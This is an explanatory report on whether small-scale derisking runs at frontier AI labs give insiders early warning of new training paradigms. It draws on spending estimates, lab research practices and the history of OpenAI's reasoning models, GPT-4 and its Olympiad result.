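# Small-scale test runs at AI labs as early warning of new training methods

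## What small test runs are and why they might give early warning

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Training one of their large models occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and using an untried method can waste all that computing time. Researchers therefore try the method first in much smaller runs, which they call derisking experiments. If a small run gives a fair idea of how the method will perform at full size, the few people who see the results may know about a jump in AI ability months before the public does.

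### Training, compute and scaling curves

Language models learn in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. After the model guesses, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the right token becomes a little more probable. Researchers track progress with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on the stage that comes after.

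That later stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL is easiest to run at length on tasks with checkable answers, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests, because a computer can score millions of attempts without a human reading them. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

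Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for both stages. Pretraining took a little under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, the chips used for training. The main RL run took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and generated more than 100 million attempts. In GPU-hours (chips multiplied by hours), that is roughly 4 million for pretraining and 7 million for RL, so the second stage can be larger than the first.

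GPU-hours are one measure of training compute. The other is the number of arithmetic operations, for which researchers have a rule of thumb in pretraining:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, which can be tried on SmolLM3, a small open model whose development Hugging Face describes in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 2 × 10²³ operations. The main run used 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours. To convert operations to GPU-hours, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) divides the operation count by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour, which is its peak rate times the share of that peak it reaches in practice. For SmolLM3 that share works out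 at about a fifth. The paper assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining and less for RL, where much of the time goes into generating attempts, so an operation count understates the GPU time RL needs.

A scaling curve relates a model's performance to the compute used to train it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a made-up example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. A researcher who has measured the first points on such a curve can fit a formula to them and predict how a larger run will perform, though the prediction may be wrong.

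Training methods improve as runs get bigger, and labs express the gain from a new method as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given performance. A multiplier of 2 halves the cost of Amodei's 40% model to $5 million. To calculate the multiplier, Reflection AI fits a curve to its existing recipe, estimates how much compute that recipe would have needed to match the new one's loss, and divides by the compute the new one used.

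### What counts as a derisking experiment

A derisking experiment is a training run, much smaller than the planned one, that tests whether a change works before a lab commits large amounts of compute to it. Hugging Face's rule is "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." It considers a change derisked once tests show that it either improves the abilities the team cares about or brings some other real benefit (lower memory use, faster answers, steadier training) without hurting performance beyond a limit the team accepts.

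Researchers commonly make a pretraining run small by either training the full-size model on less text or training a smaller model. For some SmolLM3 tests, Hugging Face trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, under 1% of what the final run used. Its usual test model had 1 billion parameters and took about a day and a half to train on eight GPUs. This used around 290 GPU-hours, roughly a thousandth of the main run's total. In either case, researchers change only one thing and compare the result with an unchanged baseline. They call this comparison an ablation.

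RL tests are different because RL needs a pretrained model to start from. Researchers can briefly run the new training stage on a model they already have, so the test may take little compute even when the model is large.

Some labs repeat each test at several model sizes to see whether a benefit grows or shrinks as models get bigger. The developers of the Ling models call their version a wind tunnel in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). The comparison is good but imperfect, because aircraft engineers have a physical theory of how airflow changes with wing size, while AI researchers mostly have curves fitted to earlier runs.

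"Small" is relative. Reflection AI's largest test models used about 6 billion parameters for each token, twice as many as the finished SmolLM3. A derisking run is defined by its purpose, which is to find out what to put in a planned bigger run. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, a write-up of a 2026 talk with Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes the aim as reducing uncertainty before the lab commits the compute.

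The bigger run is the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, or "the model with a name", as Denain and Wu put it. Labs are cautious about this run because of its size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days. Labs also train some large models that they never release. Researchers may learn a good deal from doing so, but these runs don't fit either definition well because they are neither small nor final.

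Derisking experiments are meant to reduce the risk of wasting compute, and labs run them before they begin training the large model in question. People outside the field may confuse them with safety evaluations, which test what an at least partly trained model can or will do, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or how many hacking challenges it solves. In the system card (the safety document published with a model) for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) describes running automated evaluations of dangerous capabilities throughout training, on early versions after pretraining, and on the launched model. Even the earliest of these evaluations had to wait until the large run was under way.

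Small test runs are less clearly separate from published academic experiments. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters to study how conclusions carry over from small models to larger ones. The smallest takes under an hour to train on a single GPU. A lab might run much the same experiment, but it would do so to make a particular decision rather than to answer a general question for any reader, and it might never publish the results. Magnusson (2025) observes in *DataDecide* that every AI lab builds many small models behind the scenes as it develops its language models. The non-profit institute Ai2 released a suite of such models so that outsiders could study them.

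### Paradigms and improvements

Most derisking experiments test modest changes, and foreseeing those is of little interest to anyone outside the lab. Outsiders have more reason to want warning of a new training paradigm, meaning a kind of training that gives labs a new way to turn compute into capability. An improvement gets more out of a method labs already have. Amodei makes the same distinction between "shifting the curve" and "shifting the paradigm".

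A practical test of a new training method is whether it gives a lab a new way to use compute that keeps producing better models as that compute increases tenfold, and then tenfold again, while the compute for everything else is held fixed.

RL-trained reasoning, the method behind OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024, passes this test. According to Amodei, labs mainly scaled pretraining until 2023, with a tiny bit of other training on top, and then found that spending more on RL brought large gains in mathematics and coding. This added a second scaling curve to the one for pretraining. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 likewise refers to scaling "two paradigms". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a comparison that shows the two curves are separate: OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and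 149, a difference that someone tracking only the pretraining curve would have missed.

Labs had used small amounts of RL for years, largely to make chatbots follow instructions and behave well. RL became a new paradigm when results kept improving as labs added much more compute. A single good result therefore cannot establish a paradigm. Researchers may have a sign of life, a first result suggesting that a method works at all, long before they know whether more compute will keep improving the results.

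A better optimizer does not count as a new paradigm. It reaches the same loss with less compute, but the lab still spends that compute on the same thing as before. Amodei puts typical compute multipliers at about 1.2, with some near 2 and, rarely, near 10. Even a tenfold gain would count only as an improvement here. Because the distinction is about the kind of change rather than its size, a very large improvement could matter more to the world than a weak new paradigm.

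A new attention design is harder to classify. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one, and it needs a lot of memory for long texts because the model must keep data about every earlier token. Hugging Face calculates that a model shaped like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would need 20 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens under the original design, and the figure grows in proportion to the text's length. Newer designs need less. In Beam, 48 of the units that look up earlier tokens share 8 sets of stored data, which cuts the memory to a sixth of what separate sets would need. By itself, that is plainly an improvement in efficiency. But suppose a design made it practical to process texts of many millions of tokens, and labs then discovered that training models on week-long tasks kept making them more capable. The design would have opened a new way to use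 compute, or at least removed an obstacle to it. Whether to call the design itself the paradigm is partly a matter of taste. Forecasting from a small run would be difficult, because the run might show only the memory saving, and the rest would depend on what people later did with the design.

New paradigms matter partly because they may change the speed of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. The timing matches only loosely, since the estimated turning point is in April, five months before o1-preview came out, and it does not show that reasoning models caused the change.

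### The argument for early warning

The case that insiders can see a new paradigm coming rests on five premises.

1. Labs try new methods in small runs before committing large compute.
2. A method that will work shows it months before release.
3. Small-run results tell how the method will perform at scale.
4. Those who see the results recognise what they mean.
5. Outsiders lack this knowledge.

Therefore insiders can foresee a new paradigm before the public can.

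In this argument, foreseeing a paradigm means having good reason, before its release, to think it is coming and to estimate roughly how strong it will be. This does not require certainty. The conclusion also does not imply that insiders will tell anyone, or that anyone would believe them.

The second premise is not enough on its own because it covers only methods that went on to succeed, though an early result is what people usually point to when they say that a lab "knew". A lab might see an encouraging result for every one of those methods, and equally encouraging results for twenty others that failed. An insider looking at all of these results in advance could not tell which methods would succeed. The third premise rules out this possibility, and the fourth is needed because a result can be informative without anyone reading it correctly.

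The fifth premise, that the public lacks the information insiders get from test runs, could fail while the other four hold. If published papers and rumours carried the same information as the test runs, insiders would still foresee the new paradigm, but no sooner than anyone else who was paying attention.

All five premises have to hold at once. If each has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only about 33%. The premises are probably not independent, though, and most of them can hold to different degrees. For example, the warning may be three months or twelve, and the small run may reveal the direction of an effect without its size.

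The answer affects how much weight to give a lab researcher who says that something big is coming, since that forecast may rest on results nobody else has seen or on little more than enthusiasm. It also affects whether governments and others who need time to prepare could be warned early enough to do so.

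## How labs choose among research ideas and decide what to scale up

Insiders can learn from small test runs only if labs do them, so the argument for early warning starts with how an idea gets from a researcher's proposal into a released model. Frontier labs publish little about this process. The most detailed account comes from Hugging Face, whose models are far smaller, and the other evidence comes from interviews and estimates of labs' spending.

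### From a cheap test to the final run

A team starts with a baseline, which is a model design and training setup that already work. Few teams build one from scratch. Hugging Face points out that Meta started Llama 3 from Llama 2, and Kimi K2's developers started their trillion-parameter model from DeepSeek-V3's design. Earlier teams have already found out how such a design fails, so the new team can use its compute on the changes it wants to make.

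The team then runs an ablation on each proposed change. Hugging Face, for example, tested whether SmolLM3's attention could work with shared sets of stored data, as Beam's does. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the shared version performed as well as the one with separate sets and needed much less memory, so the team adopted it. Such a test can mislead if the change has side effects. Sharing also removes parameters, which alone might make a model worse, so Hugging Face sometimes adjusts other dimensions to keep the two models about the same size.

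A change that helps becomes part of the baseline, and the team tests the next change against the new baseline. Ten optional changes can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, but testing them one after another takes only about ten runs. But changes interact, so a team that tests them one at a time may miss two that help only together. Teams with spare compute can run a leave-one-out analysis. They train one model with all the successful changes, then train further models with one change removed from each. If removing a change makes no difference, that change adds nothing in that combination.

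Researchers also have to decide what to measure. Loss is good enough for comparing many design changes but is a poor guide to choosing training text. Wikipedia is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, so a model trained on it reaches a lower loss but may be no more capable. Hugging Face also scores its test models on questions about general knowledge, science and common sense. Models this small usually can't write good answers, so the researchers check whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

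In a 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a member of the OpenAI team says that the company's internal code is the best text they have for testing models. Outsiders have never had access to the code, so a model that predicts it well cannot have memorised it from the internet.

Ideas that pass a small test go on to larger ones. If a change hurts a small model, the Hugging Face team feels safe ruling it out for the large one, but if it helps, the team wants to see it work over a longer run before trusting it. This rule saves compute but discards any method that helps only large models.

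Labs run fewer tests as the tests get bigger. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* gives figures for Tülu 3, a project in which Ai2 further trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. About 80% of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model and finished within a day on 8 or 32 GPUs. Another 19% used the 70-billion-parameter model and took two or three days on 32 or 64 GPUs. Only a handful used the 405-billion-parameter model, which needed 256 GPUs for several days. The 70-billion-parameter experiments were fewer than the 8-billion-parameter ones but probably used more compute in total.

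A rough calculation explains the pattern. Suppose a failed final run wastes all its compute. A test is then worth making if it lowers the chance of failure by more than its own cost as a share of the final run. Hugging Face's usual test cost about a thousandth of SmolLM3's main run, so it only had to lower the chance of failure by a tenth of a percentage point. A test a tenth the size of the final run has to lower it by ten percentage points. (This leaves out the delay, and also whatever the lab learns for later models.)

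Labs still run some very large tests. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained why in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Every pretraining team has to split its compute between research and scaling up its best recipe. There is a strong case for research, and Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make work on Google's Gemini models about five times faster. But researchers can't be sure which methods will "fall off the curve", or stop following the trend set by smaller runs. A team that improved only small models might collect gains that disappear at full size, and it wouldn't find out until it trained a large model. Douglas concluded that labs have to keep making big runs at the edge of what they expect to work.

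OpenAI's preparations for GPT-4.5 fit this description. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes on the same 2025 conversation, records that work began about a year before the training run, and the team mentions "a number of very large de-risking runs". Timewell adds that the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which they knew to be stable, then added new elements one by one and checked that each still helped as the scale grew. This is Hugging Face's method with far more compute. The account is good evidence that OpenAI runs tests near frontier scale, but how near remains uncertain because the team gave it after the model's release and did not say how large the biggest test was.

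A method that has passed every test may still have to wait for the last step, inclusion in the final run. According to Interconnects, labs make only a few large pretraining runs a year and have to fit improvements into them, whereas they can improve the later stages of training almost continuously. If a lab validates a pretraining change just after a large run has started, that model may not include it.

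Testing continues after the final run begins. The GPT-4.5 team said they almost always start runs with unresolved problems, and some of the changes they made during that model's run helped more than they expected. Insiders may therefore learn things from a final run that they could not have learned from any small run.

### How much compute goes into testing

Spending figures offer a check on what people at the labs say. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared three companies' total spending on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of their final training runs.

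| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese labs that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their compute spending. Denain and Wu estimated the GPU-hours used in the final training run of each released model and priced them at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Labs pay for training some months before a model comes out, so they matched each spending period with models released about a quarter later.

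The OpenAI total of $5 billion is less direct. Epoch AI derived it from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years and so counted $2 billion of research spending for 2024. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.

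The final-run costs are also uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind them. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch could only guess that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the underlying model. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, either between jobs or while someone looks for a bug.

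None of these corrections is likely to turn final runs into the bulk of OpenAI's spending. The use of the other 90% matters more for early warning. Besides derisking, that money paid for basic research, the generation of synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from) and the training of models that OpenAI never released. Nobody outside the company knows the split. But if only a tenth of the remaining $4.5 billion went on derisking runs, that would be about $450 million, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on all the final runs. The figures are consistent with a great deal of testing but don't prove that it took place.

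Hugging Face divided its compute differently from OpenAI when it developed SmolLM3. The main run used 63% of the project's 437,760 GPU-hours. More than 100 ablations together used 26%, and a restart and debugging used the rest. The average ablation therefore used less than half a percent as much compute as the main run. The comparison with OpenAI is loose, because Hugging Face counted the work on a single model and OpenAI's total covers all the company's research.

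Denain and Wu suggest that such shares might differ partly because a company behind the frontier can learn what works from papers, rumours and other companies' models, and skip many of the experiments. Hugging Face and MiniMax fit this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, can't settle it. If the idea is right, the labs most likely to discover a new paradigm also use the largest share of their compute for exploration, which strengthens the case for early warning.

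### How leaders rank and fund research bets

Researchers always want more compute than their lab has, so someone has to choose which research bets to support. A research bet is a line of research that gets people and compute before anyone knows whether it will work.

At OpenAI, chief research officer Mark Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki make many of these choices. Chen (2025) said in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* that every one to two months they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them. OpenAI had about 500 research staff at the time, fewer than two per project on average. Since the frontier models need large teams, many of the projects must be very small. Projects get compute according to their rank. Chen found it hardest to tell people that the company couldn't fund their project for now, and mentioned that researchers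 try to make "backroom deals" for GPUs.

By the following summer, OpenAI was concentrating its resources on selected bets. *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (Chen, 2026) divides the research organisation into pretraining, RL, and alignment and post-training (the work of shaping how a trained model behaves). Each group contributes three to five bets to the company's main roadmap, for a total of 9 to 15. Chen and Pachocki assign large blocks of compute to these bets and give managers flexible pools of compute to use on whatever they believe in.

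The flexible pools matter for early warning because they let people test ideas that the leadership has not chosen. Chen said several core parts of the roadmap began when a researcher came back with "cold hard evidence" for an idea nobody had steered them toward. In such a case, a junior researcher may be the first to see an early sign that an idea works, and the head of research may hear of it weeks later at the next review.

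Reasoning models, the main case here, also went through a smaller stage before OpenAI committed to a large run. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that a research project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave the team confidence it could scale the training. This one case does not show that every new paradigm will start small, though it is the case in which a lab had the most reason to hurry.

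Most projects never become core bets. If the number of projects was still near 300 in 2026, no more than about one in twenty could have been a core bet. An insider who hears of a promising result should remember that most promising projects stay small. Chen values the write-ups that researchers produce when a bet fails. These could be very useful for forecasting because they could help a reader estimate how often projects with equally good early results had failed, which outsiders have almost no way of finding out.

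Some of those failures may be due to coding errors. In the joint interview *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), Chen and Pachocki discuss bugs that can sit in the code for months and invalidate every experiment without anyone noticing. They had to work through several such problems to get the first reasoning models working. A bug may therefore lower a project's ranking and make its results on the spreadsheet look the same as those of a bad idea.

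### The dispute over risky ideas

Several people who have left OpenAI think that this system now gives unusual research too few resources. The best known is Jerry Tworek, who led the company's work on reasoning and left in January 2026 after seven years. Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which draws on ten current and former employees, reports that the leadership refused his requests for more staff and compute, which ended in a stand-off with Pachocki.

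Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to find out whether their idea worked. One former senior employee felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

Tworek thinks labs across the industry have almost stopped exploring new ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* lists three causes that he gave in an interview. Labs compete so hard to have the best model that they cannot risk a detour. Teams have fixed areas of responsibility, so research that crosses them is difficult to organise. Salaries are so high that researchers avoid projects that might cost them their jobs. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026) reports a comparison with the exploration-exploitation trade-off in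 RL, where a model that always repeats its best known move never discovers a better one.

Economics may push labs to converge even if they would all prefer more variety. Tworek compares AI models to commercial airliners, which look alike because every manufacturer faces the same costs. Stellar Moments describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, because customers can switch models at any time and a lab that explores alone risks losing them to labs that don't.

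Chen disputed this in a reply to the newspaper's report, saying that long-term, foundational research still takes up most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product.

The two sides may be counting different things. Foundational research on language models would count toward Chen's majority, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants alternatives to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Hundreds of projects can also share the same basic assumptions. People familiar with the dispute over Tworek's proposal said that Pachocki disagreed with its scientific approach and thought the existing design was more promising. Labs rank projects to make that kind of choice, and whether this one was good depends on whether the approach would have worked. Chen and Tworek also both have a stake in the answer,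 since Chen runs the system and Tworek has since founded a competing lab. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its research compute by type of project, which would settle much of the argument.

If Tworek is right, labs would still run small tests of new methods before scaling them up, but the early warning would reach different people. The Decoder reports that Tworek's new company, Core Automation, is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and RL. It also counts Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence among a growing group of new labs, many with founders from OpenAI. If the next paradigm came from one of these labs, a few dozen people there would have the early results, and researchers at OpenAI would have no more access to them than other outsiders.

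A shortage of compute could also weaken the signal from small-scale runs inside a large lab. A team without enough compute to validate its idea gets no clear result, and colleagues may wrongly conclude that the idea failed.

### Betting on one large untested run

A lab can also skip the small tests and put many new ideas into one large run. The team chooses the settings largely by judgement and finds out at the end whether the combination works. Researchers call this a YOLO run, from "you only live once".

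There are good reasons for YOLO runs. Testing changes one at a time is slow and can miss changes that work only in combination. Some methods may also show no effect in a small model, in which case more small tests would only delay the answer. An experienced researcher may guess well enough to save months. Tworek advises researchers to "run fewer experiments and think about them harder", though without arguing for YOLO runs.

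Interconnects calls managing YOLO runs well "a coveted skill", but discusses them as part of a warning that leaders sometimes order a team to follow a technical decision the experiments don't support. These orders sometimes succeed because so many techniques work, and the organisation can then learn to trust its leaders' hunches over its results. A failed YOLO run is also hard to learn from, because if ten things changed at once, nobody knows which one caused the failure.

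When a lab skips small runs, the main consequence for early warning is that insiders get less warning time. Until the large run is under way, they have only the opinions of the people who proposed the method. After that they can watch the run's progress. Epoch's estimate that GPT-4.5's final run took 90 to 165 days suggests that insiders might still learn something weeks or months before such a run ended, but they would lose the extra warning time that the year of derisking before it provided.

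Nobody has published a count of YOLO runs at frontier labs, so cost is the best guide to how common they are likely to be. Even Epoch's lowest figures for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price put the cost of GPT-4.5's final run at about $130 million. Few managers would risk that much on an untested method when a test costs a small fraction of it. Skipping the test is more tempting when the big run is cheap, and adding a new training stage to an existing model can be very cheap, as Epoch's 1% lower bound for the first reasoning models implies. A paradigm that starts this way could reach the public after little small-scale testing. The lab would still have to decide whether to repeat the training with ten or a hundred times the compute, and the cheap run would serve as the derisking experiment for that decision.

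## How many months before release a new method is seen to work

The second premise of the argument for early warning is that labs can see a method works months before release. Otherwise, they could test new methods in small runs and still learn too late for anyone to act on the results. How many months before release they can see this depends on what counts as evidence. About three years before OpenAI released o1-preview, people there were working on reasoning, but the results that convinced them came less than a year before the release. An insider could truthfully have said at either time that OpenAI had something promising, but the later claim would have deserved much more attention.

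### Four milestones

A lead time is the number of months between a milestone inside the lab and public release:

lead time = release date − milestone date

"Visible inside the lab" can refer to any of four milestones:

- The first sign of life is a result suggesting that the method works at all.
- The conclusive sign is a result that persuades the people closest to the work that the method will keep improving models as it gets more compute.
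- The decision to scale is the point at which the lab's leaders commit large amounts of compute and staff.
- The finished model exists when the final training run ends.

They usually come in this order, so an insider who waits for better evidence can give less warning. A warning at the first promising result comes earliest but will often be wrong, because many methods never get any further. By the time the model is finished, the insider will rarely be wrong about whether the method works, but there may be only weeks left before everyone else finds out.

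Sometimes a lab commits the compute before it has any sign that a method works, as in a YOLO run. Leaders may also fund a research bet for years because they think something like it has to work, which makes it hard to say when they decided to scale it.

The second premise depends mainly on the conclusive sign, since that is the earliest point at which an insider has good reason to expect success. But people often use hindsight to judge whether a result was conclusive. A result was conclusive in 2023 only if it would have persuaded a well-informed colleague at the time, whatever happened later.

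The release date here means the first day on which members of the public could knowingly use a model made with the method, even if the lab called it a preview.

### From the first experiments to o1-preview

OpenAI's work on reasoning goes back at least to 2021, when Giambattista Parascandolo joined the company to pursue it. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), he showed slides from one of his first research meetings. He had asked GPT-3, the company's best model at the time, how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilos. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think about the problem first, it worked out 203 kilos for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and added them to get the correct answer of 322.

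This was early evidence that models do better when they write out their reasoning. It wasn't yet evidence for the method behind o1, because Parascandolo had changed only the instructions and had not trained the model. The chains of thought were short and often went wrong. He also pointed out that people rarely write down their inner monologue, so a model can't learn good reasoning just by reading more text. RL offered a way around this, since the model learns from its own attempts.

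Other people at OpenAI were already working on RL for language models. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, recalls a conversation with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever in late 2021, before Brown joined the company. Brown told him that superintelligence was a long way off because nobody knew how to make language models reason in a general way. Sutskever agreed that this was the main obstacle but thought it might not be so hard to overcome. Brown later learned that Sutskever and others had been working on the problem, and he believes they had some success. The podcast's hosts mention an unconfirmed rumour that the project was codenamed GPT-Zero.

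If that early success counts as the first sign that the method worked, the lead time was between 32 and 44 months, depending on when in 2021 the success came. But Brown wasn't there, and no account describes the results of the early experiments.

The wait may have been long partly because the available models were too weak. Brown thinks the same method would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, because a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps. He also says experiments became easier to repeat as models got faster. A method can therefore show early promise and then make little progress until a better pretrained model is available. An insider who knew only about the RL experiments could not have worked out the release date.

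The reasoning project stayed small for some time. In Latent Space's *State of RL/Reasoning*, Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and later moved to the coding company Cursor, recalls that about a dozen people worked on it in the beginning and that small prototypes reasoned surprisingly accurately on maths problems. Pachocki's RLSlow project also belongs to this early stage. The prototypes and RLSlow are the closest things to derisking experiments in this history, but neither has a public date.

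Hunter Lightman, another member of the team, gives the most specific account of a turning point. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he says he had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at maths, and his team had built several special-purpose systems for it. After a number of fixes, they trained a model with the new method, and it scored higher on their maths tests than any of those systems.

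The researchers also read what the model had written. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and look for another approach, which they called backtracking. Lightman had long hoped to see this but doubted he would, because a language model only predicts the next token and seemed likely to continue from its own mistakes.

Both findings were good evidence. The score beat a strong baseline that the team had worked on for years, and the backtracking suggested that the model had learned something more general than maths tricks. A high score and a new behaviour don't show that a method will keep improving with more compute, but Brown gives a reason to expect that it would. The team had discussed many ways to make a model notice its errors, and then tried simply letting it think for longer, at least as a baseline. Backtracking and self-correction appeared without anyone designing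 them, and Brown felt it was clear that they could push the approach further. None of the participants says how large the model was or how much it improved, so outsiders can't judge how conclusive the result was.

Lightman doesn't date his turning point, but Brown says in the same interview that his own probably came around the same time. Brown later told Latent Space that "very conclusive signs of life" convinced him around October or November 2023, so Lightman's model probably dates from about that autumn. The press also reported at the time on a leaked OpenAI project named Q\*, which The Decoder identifies as an earlier name for the work that became o1.

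Pachocki's recollection roughly fits this. In the interview *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (late July 2025), he said that reaching the reasoning paradigm had been a big focus for "the past two years or so". That puts the start of the serious effort around mid-2023, a few months before the result that convinced Brown.

OpenAI then put far more resources into the work, although some of its researchers doubted that the result was that important. Maxwell Zeff reports in TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025) that after the breakthrough the company set up a team called Agents, led by the researcher Daniel Selsam, to develop the new paradigm. The team later became part of the larger o1 project. Its creation is the closest thing to a public record of the decision to scale, but the article doesn't give the month.

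OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, 10 to 11 months after the conclusive sign if that result came in the middle of October or November 2023. If it came at the start of October or the end of November, the range widens to between nine and a half and eleven and a half months. The decision to scale came later, so its lead time was shorter, but nobody has published a date for it or for the end of the final training run.

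### GPT-4, finished seven months before release

According to its system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, six and a half to seven and a half months later.

"Finished" refers to the large pretraining run. OpenAI then spent about six months making the model safer and better at following instructions, so the version that people eventually used didn't exist in August. Microsoft revealed on release day that its Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. Some people had therefore already talked to the model without knowing it was GPT-4.

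GPT-4 is weak evidence about new methods because it mainly scaled up a paradigm that labs already used. But OpenAI employees could try this much stronger model half a year before the public did, so they could observe its abilities directly instead of forecasting them from small runs. Even if a new paradigm were first seen to work only in a full-size run, employees could still have months of warning before release.

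### The Olympiad model

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the statement by Alexander Wei, who led the work. The model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. It had the same time limits as human contestants and no internet access or other tools. Three former medallists marked each proof.

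The main advance was in training models on tasks that are hard to check. An Olympiad proof runs to several pages and can take an expert hours to grade, whereas a computer can instantly mark answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A method that can handle answers as hard to grade as Olympiad proofs could extend RL to many other kinds of work, so the Olympiad result may have been an early sign of progress well beyond maths.

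In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team recalled how the project developed. Wei thought the ideas had started coming together about six months earlier, which would be around January 2025. Some colleagues were sceptical of his technique, but OpenAI let him pursue it, and he then saw progress on hard-to-check tasks. A core team of three made the final push in about two months, using models and infrastructure built by many others at the company. Wei told Scientific American that the team began this "mad dash" because its results had been improving so much.

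Even then, insiders could not confidently predict a gold medal. About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet on the model, and a colleague told him there was really no chance. The odds the colleague would have accepted imply that he put the probability of gold below one in three, though he declined the bet because betting against the team seemed like bad form. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, remembers that they still needed to improve quite a bit a month or two beforehand. By then they had seen an early sign that the method might work, but they had no conclusive evidence until the contest.

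Human contestants sat the exam on 15 and 16 July, and OpenAI published its result within days. Brown said at the time that people at a frontier lab usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that this result was brand new and had surprised many of his colleagues. His general remark supports the second premise, but the Olympiad model complicates it, because people outside OpenAI learned of the result almost as soon as most people inside did, even though they could not use the model.

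Wei said that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with the Olympiad model's level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5 was due soon, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, Wei described it as unrelated to the Olympiad model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would use the new techniques in future models. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog quoted his statement and inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally. That is plausible for mathematics, though a small team's experimental system may have been too slow or unreliable to offer as a product.

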